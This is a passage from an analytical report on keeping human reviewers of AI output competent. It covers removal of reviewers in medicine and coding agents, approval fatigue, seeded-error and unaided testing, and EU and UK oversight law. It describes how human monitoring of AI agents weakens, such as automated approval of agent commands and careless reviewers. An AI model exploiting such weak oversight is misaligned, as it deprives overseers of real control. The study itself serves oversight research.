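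In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of protest in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment might stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and asked the state to suspend the programme. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state refused. According to News From The States, officials answered that doctors were still checking each renewal and that the state could change or cancel the programme if it missed its safety benchmarks. Officials knew of no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit.

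Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that in pilots like this one doctors review only an initial set of cases before the AI begins to act independently. The American College of Physicians (2026) also asked the board to press for continued physician oversight. The first phase is meant to show whether the AI is safe, but if doctors approve renewals without much thought, their approvals will make it look safer than it is. Weak review would then lead to the removal of reviewers, though in a first phase this short, inattention would be a more likely cause of weak review than lost skill.

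Anthropic's change to Claude Code comes closest to a case of an organization removing human reviewers because AI assistance had weakened their skills. The company gave poor human review as a reason for letting an automated check approve most commands. But its test with a planted dangerous command was evidence that reviewers were careless and tired, not that they had lost skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about this "approval fatigue", but would address it differently, by having software check whatever requires no judgement and asking people only about decisions that do. An agent could also finish a logical unit of work before presenting its changes, so that the user reviews related actions together instead of approving each step.

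The reasons are simpler in two earlier examples. Oxipit presents ChestLink as relief for overworked doctors, and Mitchell Katz proposed AI-only first readings in New York to save money and screen more women.

| Case | Change in human review | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in Sweden | One radiologist instead of two for most women | Shortage of radiologists, more cancers found |
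| Prescription renewals in Utah | Doctors review each renewal only in an initial phase | Workload, access, cost, the AI's agreement with doctors |
| Claude Code | An automated check approves most commands | Users approve without reading |
| ChestLink | No radiologist for X-rays that the software confidently rates as normal | Workload |
| New York's public hospitals (proposed) | Radiologists read only the abnormal images | Cost, access |

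Organizations cited cost, workload or access in four of the five cases, the quality of the AI in two, and inattentive reviewers in one. They did not cite lost skill in any of the cases.

These are a few well-documented cases rather than a survey, and organisations don't always give their real reasons. A hospital would alarm patients if it announced that the radiologists who had read their scans had lost their skill. Lost skill could also influence a decision without anyone knowing. If radiologists get worse, an AI looks better by comparison, so managers may sincerely believe they are removing reviewers because the AI is good. Ruling this out would require comparing the AI with a reviewer whose skill had not eroded.

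Still, cost is enough to explain most of these cases, and it may be hard to avoid. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that general-purpose AI can deliver the promised savings only if people relax their oversight. A narrow tool gives an officer one score, which she can weigh against what else she knows. A general-purpose system does the analysis itself, so checking it properly may mean repeating much of the work the police force bought it to avoid.

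### Reviewers whom organisations kept

Some organisations have kept their reviewers while AI takes over more of the work. Singh and colleagues report that AI now writes about three-quarters of Google's new code, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers still approve it. They also describe how Waymo removed the drivers from its robotaxis but kept people involved as remote specialists. The cars have a lower crash rate than human benchmarks, and can request guidance from a specialist when the road is ambiguous.

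AAAI-26, an AI research conference, had an AI review submitted papers alongside human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people rated the AI's reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine measures of quality. Other results give a reason to keep the human reviewers. Among the people who ran the review process, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The human reviewers judged the papers, not the AI's output, so the case shows the value of a second opinion more than the value of checking an AI.

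An organisation with overloaded reviewers can also give them less to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, responded to a surge in submissions that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting review and position papers that had not passed peer review, and in 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. A company could similarly limit how much code its AI agents produce each week, but it would lose some of the speed it bought them for.

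Even when organisers keep human reviewers, the reviewers can largely remove themselves by having AI write their reviews. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another AI conference, were written entirely by AI.

The accounting firm that went back to manual work is the clearest example of an organisation that discovered a loss of skill and reversed it, but the firm had never removed its accountants. In many other fields the law requires a human reviewer, so an organisation that keeps one may have had little choice.

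### When removing the reviewer is the better decision

The experiments suggest that adding a person does not make a system safer on tasks where the AI is clearly stronger, though supporters of human review sometimes assume it does. Companies also have the most reason to use AI for these tasks.

Review also causes delay, which can harm people. A patient who runs out of medicine while waiting for a doctor to approve a routine renewal may be worse off than one whose AI makes an occasional mistake. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing could severely harm patients in 37% of their NOHARM cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems they tested. An AI that sometimes gives dangerous advice could therefore still be better than no advice. However, most patients would eventually see a doctor, so the 37% figure overstates the harm of a short wait.

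Some reviewers do little except take the blame. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that if reviewers keep getting more work than they can handle, their review becomes nominal, though they remain accountable for errors. A doctor with a few seconds for each AI-written plan cannot examine it, but her signature lets the company and its customers believe that someone has. Removing her would at least make clear that the AI is acting alone, and might push the company to accept responsibility or invest in a better check.

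A reviewer's time may also be more useful elsewhere. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its advice too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that doctors read the rest, with AI advice only when they are unsure. This would save time and avoid many needless corrections, but nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes.

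Another AI might catch some of an AI's mistakes. Wu and colleagues had AI systems review each other's medical advice and found that this could reduce potentially harmful errors. It worked best when a strong model gave the final review. Combining models from different companies also worked better than using models from only one, presumably because their mistakes overlapped less. An organisation could therefore remove a human reviewer and still have the work reviewed, although mistakes that all the models share would get through.

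An organisation has a weaker case for removing its reviewers if it has never given them a fair chance to be useful. Most of the studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis gave people no feedback, so they could not learn when to trust the AI. Berger and colleagues compared studies with and without feedback. With feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations). Without it, they tended to do worse (by 0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

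The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. With feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, but without feedback they fell short by 0.31. This suggests that explanations mislead people who never find out whether the AI was right. Many reviewers also work without feedback. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn for two years, if ever, that the patient had cancer. Her hospital could find that she adds nothing to the AI and remove her, even though telling her about her past mistakes might have made her worth keeping.

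## What keeps reviewers competent, and do the rules require it?

Telling reviewers how their past decisions turned out is one way to keep them useful. Nuclear plants and airlines have needed other ways, because their staff have spent decades supervising automatic systems that rarely fail. Both industries require staff to have done a minimum amount of work recently.

*Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep their licences active. That is roughly a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short has to spend 40 hours on shift under a qualified colleague, in the position she is returning to, before working alone again.

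Ordinary shifts don't prepare operators for emergencies, so they also rehearse rare failures, which they can do in a simulator. Every year they practise events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and every two years they practise a malfunction of an automatic control system. They also take an operating test each year and a written exam in each training cycle, which lasts at most two years. Those who do badly get extra training.

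Airline pilots have a lower minimum. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly, and simulator flights count. A pilot who falls short must make three takeoffs and landings under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

Both minimum requirements count work as it is currently done, however much of it a machine does. A reactor operator's shift counts even if the automatic systems ran smoothly throughout. The pilot rule doesn't mention navigating without the flight computer, which the experienced 747 pilots found much harder than controlling the aircraft. If a hospital required its radiologists to read 500 scans a quarter, a radiologist who confirmed the AI's marks all day would easily meet the target. To protect unaided skill, the hospital would have to count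 only scans that radiologists read without the AI or before seeing its output.

It is also unclear how much practice is enough. The studies of airline pilots suggest that recent practice matters, but they don't show that three landings are enough or that seven shifts are better than five. Newer American reactor rules don't set a fixed number. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient, which the regulator must approve. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations using AI adopt a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors reviewers need to catch, not on hours worked.

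Practice without the AI can also harm patients. Going by the randomised colonoscopy trials, a clinic that switched the AI off for a fifth of its patients would find adenomas in about 1.6 fewer patients per 100 overall. Many of the missed growths would be tiny, but the clinic would be accepting fewer detections now to protect its doctors' skill.

Radiologists can mostly avoid this problem by practising on old scans whose outcomes the hospital knows. They also get immediate feedback, which they rarely get from new scans. Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But an exercise may not include the variety of cases in routine work, and a doctor can't learn to steer a colonoscope by looking at old recordings.

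### Encouraging practice without counting it

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand. The FAA encouraged but did not require airlines to give pilots opportunities to practise, for example when their workload was low.

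Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more often, and had no method for finding out. Officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine randomly selected airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed their data to see how much their pilots used the autopilot.

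Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of the two allowed it in "low-threat" environments, which sounds like what the FAA had recommended, but its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Training did not reliably provide the missing practice. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots should spend flying manually. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said most pilots turned on the autopilot as soon as they could during a test, to avoid making mistakes.

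Asking pilots how much they practise would not have shown how well they fly by hand. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the 30 pilots were tested, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs, on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard. Pilots may have exaggerated their practice, or practised using displays that the test took away.

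The auditors found a similar weakness in how airlines taught pilots to monitor the aircraft, a task closer to what reviewers do. Only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring, other than by listening for the callouts pilots make when something changes. The auditors wanted the FAA to define measures of monitoring skill. The FAA agreed to describe pilots' monitoring duties, but not to base training on such measures.

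The FAA strengthened training with a rule, which airlines had to follow by 2019, requiring pilots to train and be tested on flying arrivals and departures by hand. In Europe, everyday manual practice remains voluntary. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that some airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommends manual practice but is more cautious than the FAA about practising on normal flights, and advises airlines to monitor whether pilots' flying becomes less precise as a result.

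An employer that tells its staff to work without AI now and then could repeat the FAA's mistake. Practice should be easier to record in an office than in a cockpit, because the software can log whether someone entered her own answer before seeing the AI's. But the log would record only that she practised, and the employer would still need to check whether she catches errors.

### Planting known errors

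Airports have long used seeded errors to test the people who screen baggage. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether she found it. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could otherwise go for years without learning how well its screeners detect them.

Planting errors can also keep people alert, as bursts of frequent targets did in Wolfe's search experiments. Its effect over years of real screening is less certain, because people may learn to recognise the planted images.

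Seeded errors also give an employer information that it can't get from an approval rate. Suppose that, over several months, a company plants 50 errors in an AI's work. The reviewer catches 30 of them, along with 12 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, she is catching 60% of both, so

genuine errors in the work ≈ 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

The company can estimate that the reviewer missed about eight genuine errors. The estimate is rough because a reviewer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors could easily have a true detection rate between 46% and 72%. Without the planted errors, the company could have learned almost nothing from her 12 corrections about how many mistakes she had missed.

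The method fails if the planted errors are easier to find than the genuine ones. The reviewer in the earlier example of careless approvals caught half of all errors but 80% of the obvious ones, so a company that planted only obvious errors would wrongly conclude that she catches 80% of all errors. Gan and Gan recommend planting the kinds of error that the organisation most needs its reviewers to catch. Planted errors still can't test whether reviewers catch errors that nobody has thought of, and catching those may be the main reason to have a human reviewer.

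Predictable tests can be misleading even when they cover the right problem. The auditors who examined the FAA cite a 2013 NASA study that compared pilots' responses to abnormal events in the highly scripted form used in airline training with their responses to less predictable events. It found that what pilots learn in scripted training may not carry over well to real flights. An employer would do better to vary its planted errors and not announce when it will plant them.

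Testing reviewers with planted errors also takes time and can do damage. If a company plants two errors a week, it needs almost a year to test a reviewer on 100. It must also make sure that any errors she misses never reach a patient or customer. Anthropic avoided this problem by using a test environment, though this made the test somewhat less realistic.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

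Reviewers usually see the AI's answer first. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own. An employer can prevent this by hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has entered hers.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to reduce people's overreliance on AI suggestions. About 200 participants chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than they were when shown the suggestion with an explanation. The designs did not eliminate the problem, and they helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the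 most, so a company that chooses software by asking its staff which version they prefer may reject the safer one.

The medical evidence for answering before seeing the AI's opinion is mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored slightly lower than those who consulted the AI from the start. But the AI was usually right, so following it generally raised a doctor's score, and the result doesn't show that answering first is useless. A better test would measure how many of the AI's wrong answers each group rejected.

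Forming an independent answer could also preserve the reviewer's skill, because she still does the task herself. The logic-puzzle experiment offers weak support for this. The employer also gets a record of her unaided answers. Once the correct answers are known, it can use this record to see whether she is getting worse, without interrupting her work for a test.

The main drawback of having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer is the extra time. Suppose a radiologist needs four minutes to read a scan alone and two minutes to check the AI's report. Doing both on every scan takes six minutes per scan, three times as long as only checking the report. If the hospital requires her to answer first on a randomly chosen tenth of scans, the average rises only from 2 minutes to 2.4. But she would get less practice, and she would still see the AI's answer first on the other scans.

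This method is harder to apply to AI agents. A developer can't write her own version of 10,000 lines of code before reading the agent's, but she could list the files she expects the agent to change and the unusual cases its code should handle, then compare the result with her list. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction like this where a decision matters most, and rotating people between tasks to protect their attention. If the friction is too frequent, people may start entering careless answers just to see the AI's.

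### Testing with the AI switched off

Gan and Gan propose measuring review skill directly, by giving the same people new cases with and without the automated checker they normally use. Some cases contain errors and others are clean, and independent experts establish the correct answers beforehand. The researchers then calculate the sensitivity index, d′, for each condition.

In their example, people working without the checker catch 50% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct work, which gives a d′ of 1.645. With the checker, they catch 91.1% at the same false-alarm rate, for a d′ of 2.993. Since independent evidence adds up in squares of d′, the checker contributes

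2.993² − 1.645² = 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25

The organisation can compare this contribution with the checker's performance alone on the same cases. In the example, the checker's own d′ is 2.5, and 2.5² is also 6.25, so people are using all of its evidence and all of their own. If they simply copied the checker, they would score 2.5 with it, and its apparent contribution would fall to 6.25 − 2.71 = 3.54. The shortfall would suggest that they were deferring to the checker, although it could also mean that they and the checker relied on some of the same evidence. A shortfall can also occur when the checker reports only pass or fail, because people can't see how confident it was.

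Testing the checker alone can also reveal a failure that no one has noticed. If its d′ falls on new cases from current work, it may have stopped working properly, perhaps because the work has changed. The unaided tests should also include these unfamiliar cases, because people will face them if the checker fails for this reason.

The main weakness of unaided testing is that small tests reveal only large losses. With 100 error cases and 100 clean ones, the standard error of d′ in the example is about 0.25. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35, because both tests contribute error. A reviewer's d′ would have to fall by about 0.7 before an organisation could distinguish the drop from chance variation by the usual standard. At a constant false-alarm rate, that is a drop from catching 50% of errors to about 25%.

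A smaller loss could still do a lot of harm. In Gan and Gan's example, one period without practice or training lowers the detection rate from 50% to about 45%. To detect such a drop in one person, each test would need about 3,500 cases with errors and 3,500 without, and nobody is likely to assemble that many.

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the false-alarm rate, so adding clean cases makes the test more precise. Using 400 of them instead of 100 cuts the standard error from 0.25 to 0.16. An organisation can also combine reviewers' results. If 20 reviewers each take the smaller test twice, on different cases, their average could reveal a drop from 50% to about 44%. This would show that the reviewers as a group were getting worse, but not which of them needed retraining.

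Even the smaller test, with 200 cases at two minutes each, takes almost seven hours, and testing with and without the checker takes twice as long. It can still show whether people are close to a demanding target. To catch 90% of errors unaided, the people in the example would need a d′ of 2.93, far above the 1.645 they have. Two days of testing would therefore show an organisation that it couldn't rely on them to replace a failed checker.

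### If no competent reviewer is ready

An organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve if it has an alternative available in time when the usual checker fails. Gan and Gan list several, including a second source of checking, a safe delay, suspending the service or bringing in outside experts.

A second check helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If two checks each catch 60% of errors independently, they catch 84% together. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing. This could happen if a human reviewer and a second AI both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

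The EU's AI Act will require at least two competent people to separately confirm a match made by a system that identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some uses in policing and border control. The rule gives no protection if the second person sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, or if both have lost the same skill.

Some decisions can be delayed more safely than others. A hospital can usually postpone a routine screening result until a specialist is available, but not a scan of someone who may be bleeding in the brain. Even where delay is safe, the organisation has to notice that something is wrong and have somewhere to send the postponed work. Suspending the service is safest when the service is optional. A software company can stop releasing new features for a week more easily than a hospital can stop treating patients.

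### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on human oversight. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems and mainly concerns how companies build them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since flawed advice misled even the trained doctors in Qazi's trial.

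Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan observe that the act doesn't specify how people should maintain this competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify it. One could read the article as imposing a continuing duty, since a reviewer who has lost her skill no longer has the necessary competence. But an organisation that only checks her qualifications when it appoints her may never discover the loss.

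Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| Use of AI | Date when the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses that the act itself lists as high-risk | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI covered by EU product-safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
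| Systems intended for use by public authorities | Compliance required by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A system from the first group that is on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early, and some reviewers could work for years with systems that the oversight rules don't cover. Medical devices fall under product-safety law, so the hypothetical radiologist's X-ray tool would probably have until August 2028 to comply.

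The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A high-risk system that meets these standards will count as complying with the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management. The others were still in development. They could still include tests of whether people can oversee a system, but the law does not guarantee that they will.

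The amendments also weakened a duty to educate staff about AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI had a sufficient understanding of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to take measures that support this understanding, on the grounds that the stricter duty burdened smaller companies in particular. Its preamble describes AI literacy as lifelong learning, which comes closer than Article 26 to saying that competence needs upkeep, although understanding AI is a different skill from reading a scan.

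Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act already overregulates high-risk AI and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and buy time. Testing every reviewer regularly would add to the burden. Lawmakers could require tests only for work where a missed error can cause serious harm, much as the United States requires far less practice from operators of small research reactors than from those at power plants.

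Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. An organisation can avoid the restriction by having a human take part, which gives it a reason to keep reviewers even when they add little. To keep this from becoming a formality, regulators require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data, according to the World Economic Forum article. The article objects that European rules largely assume the relationship between human competence and the machine's ability is stable. It proposes requiring reviewers to show that they can override the system and to practise regularly without it.

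The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more situations, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Much of the human review therefore now happens after the decision, and only for people who ask. Officials who handle complaints may then see few ordinary cases, which makes it harder for them to judge whether the machine got an unusual one wrong. The act does not specify how these officials should stay in practice.

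These laws look sparse next to the rules for reactors and aircraft:

| Rule | Required recent practice | Required repeat testing | Return after a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power plants | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Yearly operating test and regular written examinations | 40 supervised hours |
| US airlines | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Proficiency checks | Three supervised takeoffs and landings |
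| EU AI Act, Article 26 | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| GDPR, Article 22, and the UK's 2025 changes | None specified | None specified | None specified |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a general law on AI covers everything from recruitment to medicine and can't set the same minimum amount of practice for every field. Some professions also have their own continuing-education rules. But course hours don't show whether someone can still find an AI's mistakes, and the AI Act doesn't make any authority responsible for setting a practice minimum for each profession.

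### Can an oversight rule do harm?

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms used by governments, and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. A government can, he argued, adopt a questionable algorithm because an official will check it, then blame the official when the algorithm goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have a say before the agency could use the algorithm.

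Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm and, citing Green, that some oversight may be humanly impossible. To address this, they say overseers need to understand the system well enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. Overseers should also share the work with others, such as developers who look for patterns across many cases and compliance officers who can order changes. Because Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, a person who only signs forms would not count as an overseer.

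This is a good answer in principle, but an organisation can assign all these roles without checking whether anyone catches errors. Seeded errors and unaided tests could provide the evidence Green wants. They could also show where he is too pessimistic, because people improved on the AI in some of the tasks Vaccaro and colleagues analysed.

Abolishing oversight rules would not get rid of the flawed systems either. An agency that no longer had to employ a reviewer might keep its algorithm and save the salary. Green's proposal avoids this by making the agency justify the system first, but approval before launch is not enough if reviewers lose skill through working with the AI. An agency could show in a test that its officials catch most errors, receive permission and still be relying on that result five years later. It would have to repeat the test for as long as it used the system.
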